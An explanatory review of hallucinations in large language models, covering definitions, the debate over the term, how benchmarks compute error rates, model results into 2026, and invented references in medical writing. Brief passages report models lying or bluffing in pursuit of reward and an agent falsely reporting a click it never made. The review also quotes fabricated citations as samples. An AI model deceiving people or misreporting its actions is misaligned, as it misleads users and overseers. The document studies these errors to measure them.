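# Hallucinations and errors in large language models, with examples from medicine and scientific writing

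## What counts as a hallucination?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and they answer questions, summarise documents and help to draft papers. They also sometimes make false statements that sound fluent and confident, which researchers call hallucinations.

The word "hallucination" covers quite different kinds of error. For *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT*, Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023) asked ChatGPT for evidence on a biological subject and received five references from the early 2000s. No papers with those titles existed, and the identification numbers, from the medical index PubMed, belonged to unrelated work. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a transcript that a model made from a recording. The speaker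 said only that they had fallen ill with some serious virus in about 2001, but the transcript adds that they took "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", a drug that does not exist. A reader can catch the invented drug by playing the recording, but has to search the literature to catch the invented references.

### How a language model produces text

A model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. It processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Because the choice involves chance, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

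The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token across a very large collection of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly. Post-training then uses example answers, ratings and rewards to turn it into an assistant. Once training ends, that version of the model has no record of later events. Developers partly fill this gap with retrieval, in which the system fetches documents from the web or a database and gives them to the model before it answers.

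Without retrieval, the model looks nothing up and produces true and false sentences by the same computation. Often the most probable next word is also the true one. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, gives the example of "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", where the likeliest next word makes the sentence true. Errors tend to occur where the general pattern is strong but the particular fact is rare. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, with no web search. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles, one from Harvard in 2005 and one from MIT in 2007. All three titles are plausible for a computer scientist, but none is correct, and the dissertation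 dates from 2001.

A model can learn what a dissertation title looks like from thousands of examples, but only a few texts contain the wording of this one. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to some errors of this sort even when every training text is correct. Precise detail and confident phrasing are at least weak evidence that a human author looked something up, but they are almost no evidence that a model did.

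### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model received. This definition excludes garbled text, because it isn't plausible. It also excludes short stories that users ask for and guesses that the model labels as guesses, because neither is presented as fact.

The definition covers both factual errors and faithfulness errors. A factual error contradicts the facts about the world, whether or not the model had a source. A faithfulness error contradicts the text or recording the model had to work from, or adds something it does not support. One sentence can be both. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary saying that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article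 says the agency approved it in 2019. If the article had given the wrong date, a summary that repeated it would have been faithful to the article but factually wrong.

An answer can also be true and still be a faithfulness error. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a document which states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If the user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, the answer is correct about the world but contradicts the document.

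References can be wrong in both ways. A fabricated reference, like the five that ChatGPT supplied, cites a work that does not exist. An unsupported citation points to a real work that does not say what the author cites it for. This error is harder to catch because the link works and the title is genuine.

Much of the literature uses the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", whose meanings have changed. In research on automatic summaries, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither confirms nor rules out. Bang and colleagues use "intrinsic" for any conflict with the input, including unsupported additions, and "extrinsic" for a conflict with the training data. Kalai and colleagues extend "extrinsic" to include conflicts with external reality. If a summary correctly names a vaccine's manufacturer but the source article doesn't,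 the addition is extrinsic under the older definition and intrinsic under that of Bang and colleagues. A rate of "extrinsic hallucinations" therefore means very little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) defends the older pair, arguing that the split between factuality and faithfulness confuses the cause of an error with the test that reveals it. This objection has some merit for explaining errors, but it matters less for counting them, because a checker can compare an answer with a source or with the world but can rarely see why the model went wrong. Definitions that refer to training data are also hard for a checker to apply. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts even a true statement, such as a lucky guess, as a hallucination if no training text supports it. Few people outside the developer could apply that rule, since developers seldom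 publish their training data. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and by asking about things that do not exist anywhere.

### Stating the reference

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace most of these disagreements to an unstated choice about what counts as true. Suppose a model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but one who tests general knowledge would mark it correct.

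Their remedy is to write the choice down. An evaluation has to name a reference world W (a document, a database, the real world as of some date), a view V (the part of W that the model can see) and a conflict policy P (which source wins when two disagree). The checker then breaks the model's answer y to an input x into separate claims, the set C(y), and a truth function T assigns each claim the value true, false or unknown. The rule is short:

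y hallucinates if and only if some claim c in C(y) has T(x, c) = false.

With the passage as W, the reply about Holmes is a hallucination. With the real world as W, it is not.

The third value, "unknown", affects which errors count as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Freedonia, an invented country in a Marx Brothers film. The model has retrieved a document stating that Freedonia has no capital, but it answers that the capital is Freedstadt and the population is two million. The claim about the capital is false. The population is unknown because the document doesn't mention it, so under the rule that claim is not a hallucination. Researchers who study summaries would certainly count it as one. The definition can be made to agree with them by assuming that the source is complete, as Liu and colleagues do in their own example of a news summary,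 but the definition doesn't include that assumption. It is therefore more useful for listing what to check than for deciding whether a claim is a hallucination.

### What is not a hallucination, or not only that

An omission is something important that an answer or summary leaves out. Kim and colleagues asked a model to interpret the laboratory results in a published hospital case of a patient with cancer. The model did not report a markedly raised lactate level, a warning sign that tissues are short of oxygen. Every sentence in an answer with an omission can still be true. Omissions need to be counted separately, if only because a model can lower its hallucination rate by writing less.

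A different problem, the accepted false premise, arises when a model repeats or builds on a falsehood in the user's input. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks about Storyhouse, a bookshop in Hong Kong that does not exist, and the model replies that the shop is known for its unique collections of novels. The user introduced the shop, but the detail about the novels is an ordinary invention by the model. Tests of this kind mainly measure whether a model challenges a false premise, and their results do not carry over to questions that people ask in good faith.

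Whether outdated answers count as hallucinations is more contentious. A model with training data up to September 2023, asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, names Tokyo, which is a factual error. Bang and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination because the answer agrees with everything the model had seen, whereas Kim and colleagues list outdated references among their main types of medical hallucination. The distinction makes no difference to a patient who receives a superseded dose, but it should matter to developers, because giving a model newer documents corrects outdated answers and does little to stop it from inventing things.

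Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning errors count as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and some answers from Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were as high as 6 and 7. Kalai and colleagues treat these as hallucinations because a false count is a false statement, however the model arrived at it. Liu and colleagues want to exclude planning errors, where the model has the facts right but chooses a bad action. For example, an AI agent (a model that operates software) hallucinates if it reports clicking a "Submit" button that isn't on the page, but makes a planning error if it describes the page correctly and clicks the wrong button.

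Deliberate deception is a further category. A lie requires a speaker that represents one thing as true and states another. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) treats cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward as separate, and Liu and colleagues likewise separate confident bluffing, which training may have rewarded, from a wrong picture of the world. This distinction between causes is sound, but it is hard to apply to an answer alone because a lie, a bluff and an honest mistake can consist of the same words. Evidence of deception has to come from outside the answer, such as from the model's internal activity.

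A model can abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying that it does not know, instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Whether a model abstains at the right moments depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong often. If it gives a hundred answers at 70 per cent confidence, about seventy are correct and thirty are wrong.

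### Six errors, two definitions

Researchers also disagree about how broadly to define the word. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations narrowly, as "plausible falsehoods". Kim and colleagues define a medical hallucination as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. The table applies both definitions to six errors from Kim and colleagues. They wrote the trial, the heart failure claim and "Penmerol" to illustrate their categories, and the others come from model outputs.

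| Error | Class | Plausible falsehood? | Misleading medical content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transcript contains "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", which the speaker never mentioned | Faithfulness error | Yes | Yes |
| An answer reports 90% efficacy in a Phase III drug trial that never took place | Factual error, and a fabricated reference if a citation comes with it | Yes | Yes |
| An answer names lung infections as the primary cause of congestive heart failure | Factual error | Yes | Yes |
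| A user asks about "Penmerol", a drug that does not exist, and the answer recommends it | Accepted false premise | Yes | Yes |
| An account of laboratory results leaves out a high lactate level | Omission | No | Yes, if the gap misleads |
| A patient's note records no edema, and the summary records no leg swelling | Disputed | Probably not | Yes, according to Kim and colleagues |

The narrow definition catches four of the six. The broad one catches five, and all six if omissions count as misleading content.

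Some of the labels depend on details outside the answer. If the model had come up with the name "Penmerol" itself, the error would be simply factual. Kim and colleagues classify the heart failure claim under reasoning, although the example is only a false sentence, with no reasoning shown.

The leg swelling is the disputed case. Edema is swelling from fluid trapped in the tissues. Kim and colleagues mark "leg swelling" as a hallucinated symptom because edema can affect any part of the body and the note did not mention legs. But the summary lists leg swelling among the things the patient *denied*, and a patient without edema anywhere has none in the legs. The summary added a detail by a strict word-for-word standard, but it looks like a fair paraphrase when judged by what follows from the note, and many clinicians would probably accept it. A study that marks every such change will report a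 much higher hallucination rate than one that counts only changes in meaning.

The broad definition has an advantage in medicine because it covers harmful instructions as well as false statements. In another of Kim and colleagues' illustrations, a model responds "Prescribe amoxicillin" for a patient whose notes record a severe allergy to penicillin, the class of drugs that includes amoxicillin. The instruction is neither true nor false, so a count of falsehoods could miss it, and it might do more damage than anything in the table. However, whether a response is "misleading" depends partly on the reader, so two physicians may disagree about it, and a single rate then combines invented drugs with poor advice. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026) notes that Kim and colleagues tied more than 64 per cent of the hallucinations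 they identified to limits in reasoning rather than missing knowledge. That finding depends heavily on their decision to count reasoning errors as hallucinations.

A paper's headline definition also doesn't always determine what gets counted. Physicians who annotated model answers to 20 hospital cases for Kim and colleagues chose from a list of error types that included unsupported medications, unsupported procedures and contradicted facts. This is closer to a test of faithfulness than to the headline definition, "any misleading content". The annotation instructions are usually a better guide to a published rate than the definition in the abstract. Some researchers now avoid relying on one definition. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), for example, uses one test that checks answers against supplied documents and three that supply no documents.

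### Where the word came from

"Hallucination" was originally a positive term in image processing, as *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (2025) recounts. It described software that sharpened a blurred picture of a face by adding detail that the input did not contain, which was useful for face recognition. By 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy was using the word for a small language model that had made up a link in a citation. Later that decade, machine translation researchers adopted it for output unrelated to the input sentence, and researchers working on summaries extended it to any passage that the source document did not support. These tasks all had a source to check against. Chatbots often have none, and the meaning widened again to include untrue statements.

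An early public case in science was Galactica, a language model that Meta released on 15 November 2022 to store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge. It came with a warning that language models are prone to hallucinate. When asked to draft a paper on creating avatars, it cited a nonexistent paper and attributed it to a real researcher in the field. Meta withdrew the model after two days, amid complaints about inaccurate and offensive output. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, newspapers began calling its mistakes hallucinations, and the Cambridge Dictionary added this sense of the word in 2023.

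### The dispute over the word

The simplest objection to the term "hallucination" is that a hallucination is an experience, and language models do not perceive anything. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this but still use the term. Clinicians have raised other objections. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, worry that the term stigmatises people who hallucinate, and propose "AI misinformation" instead. Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia*, prefers "fabrications and falsifications". These are the standard terms for research misconduct, so they convey how serious the errors are, but they also suggest an intent that nobody has shown.

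"Confabulation" is the most popular alternative term. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a more exact metaphor would help both researchers and the public understand the technology. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) explains that confabulations in people are false memories that fill gaps, typically in dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, with no intention to deceive. The term fits an invented dissertation title rather well, but it is less suited to a summary that contradicts its source, because there is no gap to fill. Farquhar and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in picking tokens. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right variant of the protein KRAS,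 G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. By this definition, a misconception that the model repeats every time is not a confabulation.

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, proposed in 2024 that the false statements of language models be called "bullshit" instead of "hallucinations". They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished the bullshitter, who is indifferent to the truth, from the liar, who cares about it enough to hide it. They argue that language models are built to produce convincing text, and that their false statements come from the same process as their true ones. In their view, "hallucination" wrongly implies that a system normally sees the world correctly and sometimes misperceives it, which suggests the wrong remedy of giving it something real to look at. They also distinguish "hard" bullshit,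 which requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They are confident that language models produce soft bullshit, but more tentative about whether they produce the hard kind.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, finds earlier replies to this argument incomplete and tries to answer it on its own terms. Routledge maintains that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, and that indifference to truth without such a motive is not bullshitting. An actor rehearsing lines, for example, is indifferent to their truth but is not bullshitting. Routledge also argues that a model can track truth indirectly, much as a compass responds only to a magnetic field but still helps a walker find north.

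The disagreement about motive is largely about how to read Frankfurt. The evidence on whether models are indifferent to truth is mixed. Developers often use post-training to reduce false statements, which is hard to reconcile with the view that these systems are built only to convince. However, Kalai and colleagues show that most standard tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing, which is close to the indifference the Glasgow philosophers described. Liu and colleagues report that retrieval substantially reduces hallucinations, which weakens the philosophers' doubts about that remedy, although models still misread the documents they receive.

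Changing the metaphor may not help much. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* (2026) objects to "hallucination" because it presupposes perception, and to "confabulation" and "bullshit" because they presuppose an agent with some stance towards the truth. The case for keeping "hallucination" is mostly practical. Liu and colleagues consider it too entrenched to ban or replace, and would rather have everyone who reports a hallucination rate state what the answers were checked against, what the model had access to, and which source prevailed when sources disagreed.

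## How are hallucinations counted, and do newer models make fewer?

A model's hallucination rate depends on which questions a tester asks and what the tester divides the errors by. Monperrus (2026), a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, asked 29 models about his own biography and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 models invented nothing. A few months earlier, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had reported a hallucination rate of 81 per cent for GPT-5 on hard professional questions. The two tests asked very different questions and also calculated their results differently. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49 per cent of the professional questions. The 81 per cent is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

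### One hundred questions, several rates

Suppose two models receive the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 25 wrong, and declines 15. Model B gets 65 right and 35 wrong, and declines none. In the formulas below, c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partly correct ones (zero here), i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
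|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) | 60/100 = 60% | 65/100 = 65% |
| Errors per question | i / (c + p + i + a) | 25/100 = 25% | 35/100 = 35% |
| Errors per attempted answer | i / (c + p + i) | 25/85 = 29% | 35/100 = 35% |
| Errors among answers that were not correct | i / (p + i + a) | 25/40 = 62.5% | 35/35 = 100% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | 35 | 30 |

Model B is more accurate than Model A but worse on every other measure. Both developers can therefore truthfully advertise their models, B's for being more accurate and A's for hallucinating less.

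The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, but a different penalty could be chosen. If the penalty were less than half a point, B would come first. A student using a chatbot to revise for a quiz might accept such a low penalty, but a pharmacist checking a dose would want a much higher one.

The fourth line needs the most care, because some testers call it simply "the hallucination rate". A third model that gets 90 questions right, gets 9 wrong and declines one would make about a third as many errors as A. But its rate on this line would be 90 per cent, because it declined only one of the 10 questions it didn't get right. This line measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't know the right one. A user who wants to know how often an answer will be wrong needs the second or third line.

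The reported error rate also depends on whether testers count wrong claims or answers that contain an error, because a long answer can contain dozens of claims. The news site Aigazine reported both kinds of figure from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the document in which the developer describes the model's tests. On prompts that imitated real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8 per cent of its claims wrong, but 5.8 per cent of its responses contained at least one major error.

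### What the main tests measure

The simplest tests use short factual questions with one right answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA is the best known. In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues used it to compare two OpenAI models. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 52 per cent. A ranking by accuracy would put the older model slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

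The newer model's improvement came entirely from declining to answer far more often, not from greater knowledge. It was still poor at identifying which questions it could answer correctly, since 26 of the 48 answers it gave were wrong.

SimpleQA no longer separates the best models well. Kalai and colleagues note that some systems get nearly everything right on it. Testers have moved to revised or harder sets. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and an internal set called 100Q-Hard. Anthropic ran all three without web search and treated the net score as the main result. On 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview answered 60.1 per cent correctly and was unsure about 12.9 per cent, which leaves 27 per cent wrong. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41 per cent correctly.

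AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020.

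The tested model gets no documents or tools. It is instructed to answer only if it is confident, and to prefer declining to being wrong. A second model then grades each answer. For example, when the model is asked for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, that counts as an abstention.

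Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy, the net score and a hallucination rate (the fourth line of the table above). Jackson and colleagues themselves point out that a model that declined every question would get a net score of zero. In November 2025, that would have ranked it fourth out of 36. The most cautious real model attempted 42 per cent of the questions.

The current version (v1.1) uses 3,000 questions and a single run, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The questions are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. In the company's overall ranking of models, accuracy on this test counts twice as much as avoiding hallucinations, so guessing is still somewhat rewarded. A later section explains how such rewards affect training.

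Faithfulness tests instead check an answer against a document that the tester supplies. The model's prior knowledge matters much less, so a high score on AA-Omniscience is weak evidence that a model will summarise a contract accurately. Artificial Analysis runs one legal test, built with the legal AI company Harvey, that has 120 private tasks and checks each piece of work against the task's source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets all the other criteria. Counting by sentence would give a much lower error rate, since one invented sentence in a fifty-sentence memo is an error rate of 2 per cent by sentence but 100 per cent by memo.

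### Results for the newest models

The best models make far fewer factual errors than the best models of a year ago, at least on AA-Omniscience. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so the rest were wrong at least as often as right. By December 2026 the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, announced on 9 November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives it a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent.

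The table covers OpenAI's GPT-5 and several Claude models. Some figures are calculated from the published ones, so rounding could shift the wrong-answer figures by a point and those in the last column by several points.

| Model | Version of the test | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Net score | Errors among answers that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | Original | 39 | 49 | −10 | 81% |
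| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | Original | 36 | 31 | 5 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Original | 65 | 22 | 43 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Original | 67 | 24 | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | v1.1 | 79 | 12 | 67 | about 57% |

Claude 4.1 Opus gave 31 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Fable 5.2 gave 12. But when Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it is if anything slightly more likely than the older model to give a wrong one (last column). Claude's errors fell over the year because the newer model could answer more of the questions correctly.

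The testers' own explanations fit this. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. When Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, seven points ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the lead mainly to higher accuracy. It also observed that accuracy on this test rises strongly with size among models with published weights.

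Newer versions do not always make fewer errors, however. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5 and got more of them right, but also got more wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its own tests of Mythos 5.1, which abstained less than Mythos 5 and had a slightly lower net score. (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable.) The news site The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had a net score 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate was also 14 points higher, at 50 per cent, because it answered more often when uncertain. In OpenAI's figures, the share of claims that were wrong rose from 1.1 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

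Fable 5.2 seems to make fewer errors than Fable 5.1 both because it knows more and because it more often declines to answer when it doesn't know. Wrong answers fell from 24 in 100 questions to about 12. Fable 5.2 failed to give a correct answer to 21 questions in 100, and if it had guessed as often as Fable 5.1 when it didn't know the answer, it would have answered about 15 of those wrongly. Most of the drop therefore came from knowing more, and a smaller part from declining to answer more often. This split is only rough because the two models took different versions of the test.

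Google's models now make fewer errors mostly because they decline to answer more often. On the original test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54 per cent and a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, or about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon now have hallucination rates of 4 per cent, the lowest on the leaderboard, so neither can be wrong on more than four questions in 100. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the highest net score when v1.1 launched on 27 October was 48, for Claude Opus 5.5. Argon was among the models tested, so it can't have answered much more than half of the questions correctly. These scores therefore don't show that it can answer more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro Preview could.

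Fable 5.2 gives the most right answers, but the two Gemini models give fewer wrong ones, so which is better depends on how much the user minds wrong answers. If Artificial Analysis penalized errors more heavily, Fable 5.2's lead over the Gemini models would shrink and might reverse.

OpenAI's standing is less clear. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra led the original test with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2, run at three different settings, now holds the top three places for both net score and accuracy, so those lists don't show how close GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has come.

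The same earlier ranking shows why hallucination rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. The lowest rate, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. A model can get such a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong, even if it can answer very few correctly.

Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6. Without knowing how many questions each model declined to answer, a reader can't tell whether this improvement resembles Fable's or Gemini's.

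### Weak points in the measurements

Jackson and colleagues tested each AA-Omniscience question on models from many leading companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it even though they have not got worse. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models, but are of little use for predicting how often a chatbot will answer everyday questions wrongly.

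Selecting questions this way can also make later models look better than they are. Some questions were included because the models available at the time happened to miss them, and a new model with different gaps would get some of these right without knowing more overall. This probably explains a little of the progress since 2025, but it seems unlikely to account for a rise in accuracy from 36 to 79 per cent.

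The tests of factual recall described here also exclude web search, which many chatbots now use. Jackson and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a model needs background knowledge to search well, for instance to recognise an acronym in the question. That is a fair reason to measure recall, but the results don't show how often a chatbot that searches makes errors. The HalluHard benchmark, which tests models with and without search, is discussed in the section on what reduces hallucinations.

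The prompt also told the model to answer only if confident, an instruction few people type into a chatbot. Gemini 4's low rates show that it can hold back uncertain answers when told to, but it may do so less often without the instruction.

Some scores reflect more than one model. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with a fallback that passes questions flagged by safety filters to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. In June this happened in about 8 per cent of tasks across all the company's tests, mostly on scientific questions, and AA-Omniscience was one of the tests affected. The entries for Fable 5.2 also use a fallback.

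The graders are usually models themselves. For the original AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did. A Google model might favour Google's models, although there is less room for this when comparing numbers such as "28.0" and "24.8" than when grading free-form answers. Monperrus tested models as graders of statements about his own life, where he knew the truth, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines the share of hallucinations that a grader catches with the share of the statements it flags that are in fact hallucinations, and a perfect score is 1.

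A grader of that quality is good enough to rank models that are wrong half the time, but less adequate for measuring very low error rates. If a grader wrongly flagged one true claim in every 200, it would add half a percentage point to the measured error rate, more than half of the 0.8 per cent that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2.

Human grading has problems too, as research on health shows. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged language models' answers. The panels usually had five members or fewer, most often clinicians from a single specialty. Many studies used five-point scales and scoring guides that the researchers devised themselves. According to the review, the main weaknesses were subjective judgements, indicators that differed from study to study, and a narrow range of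 questions and settings.

The studies assessed accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Readers cannot convert an average accuracy of 4.2 out of 5 into a number of false statements, because the same average could come from many answers with small flaws or from a few dangerous answers among many perfect ones. Averages from two studies are hardly comparable if each team wrote its own scoring guide. The review covers only studies published up to July 2025, so none of the 71 tested the 2026 models discussed above.

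## How often do models invent references when asked for them?

References are easier to grade than most answers, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Many researchers have asked models for references and then looked up every one. Without web search, even the strongest models in the latest such test invented a reference at least one time in ten, and some small models did so nearly every time. With search, models seem to invent references less often, but they still commonly get details wrong.

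### Why an invented reference looks real

In April 2023, Moskatel and Zhang asked ChatGPT whether each of 47 drugs prevents migraine, and requested three citations per drug "if they exist" (*The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, 2023). Of the 115 different papers it cited, 76 (66 per cent) did not exist. One of these was "Erenumab in Chronic Migraine: Patient-Reported Outcomes From the Phase 3b LIBERTY Study", supposedly published in *Neurology* in October 2020. ChatGPT supplied authors, volume, issue, pages, a PubMed number and a DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code that leads to a publication's web page).

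Most of the parts are real or nearly so. Erenumab is an approved migraine drug, and a real paper is titled "Erenumab in chronic migraine: Patient-reported outcomes in a randomized double-blind study". The DOI leads to an article in *Neurology*, but on another subject. The PubMed number belongs to a paper about COVID-19 and children with diabetes. ChatGPT also summarised the supposed findings, including a significant improvement in patients' quality of life. A reader who clicked the DOI and saw the right journal might stop checking, but searching for the exact title would have exposed the problem.

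Other invented references mix details from several real papers. For *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique. One answer combined authors from one real paper, the opening words of another's title, and a real journal.

### How researchers check a reference

For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) searched Google Scholar, PubMed, library catalogues and publishers' websites for each work ChatGPT cited. They counted a work as real if they found one with the same or nearly the same title and authors. They treated a wrong journal, year or page number as an error in a real reference. Before calling an article invented, they also looked through the cited journal issue.

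Other teams define a hallucinated reference differently. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, called a reference hallucinated if any two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so a real paper cited with the wrong first author and year would count. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, compared only titles, so a real title with invented authors would pass. These differences matter because a reader can usually find a real paper despite a wrong page number, but cannot find an invented one.

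### Early results

Walters and Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 general topics, such as Brexit and the purpose of Stonehenge. GPT-3.5 invented 55 per cent of its 222 references, and GPT-4 invented 18 per cent of its 414. Among the real references, 43 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 24 per cent of GPT-4's contained a substantive error, most often in a number such as the year or the pages. The two models invented 70 per cent of the book chapters they cited.

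Chelli and colleagues set a harder task, asking the models for trials that met the criteria of 11 published reviews of trials on the rotator cuff, a group of shoulder muscles and tendons. The hallucination rate was 39.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 28.6 per cent for GPT-4 and 91.4 per cent for Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini). GPT-4's rate was higher than in Walters and Wilder's test, but the topic was narrower and hallucination was defined differently, so the two results don't conflict.

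In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested whether the topic affects how often a model invents references. They asked GPT-4o for two reviews on each of three mental disorders, and 35 of its 176 references (19.9 per cent) were invented. The rate was 6 per cent for major depression, which has a very large literature, 28 per cent for binge eating disorder and 29 per cent for body dysmorphic disorder. For binge eating disorder, it rose from 17 per cent in a general review to 46 per cent in one on digital treatments. The rates for each disorder and type of review come from only one or two reviews, so the gap between depression and the other disorders is more reliable than any single percentage.

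### Twenty-six models on biomedical references

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest recent test in medicine. It took 69 passages from published papers in ten fields, such as cardiology and oncology, and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. The 26 models, from eight developers, had to supply the missing reference with its title, authors, journal, year and a PubMed number or DOI. They were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and none had web search. Repeated runs with two versions of the prompt gave 24,518 usable responses.

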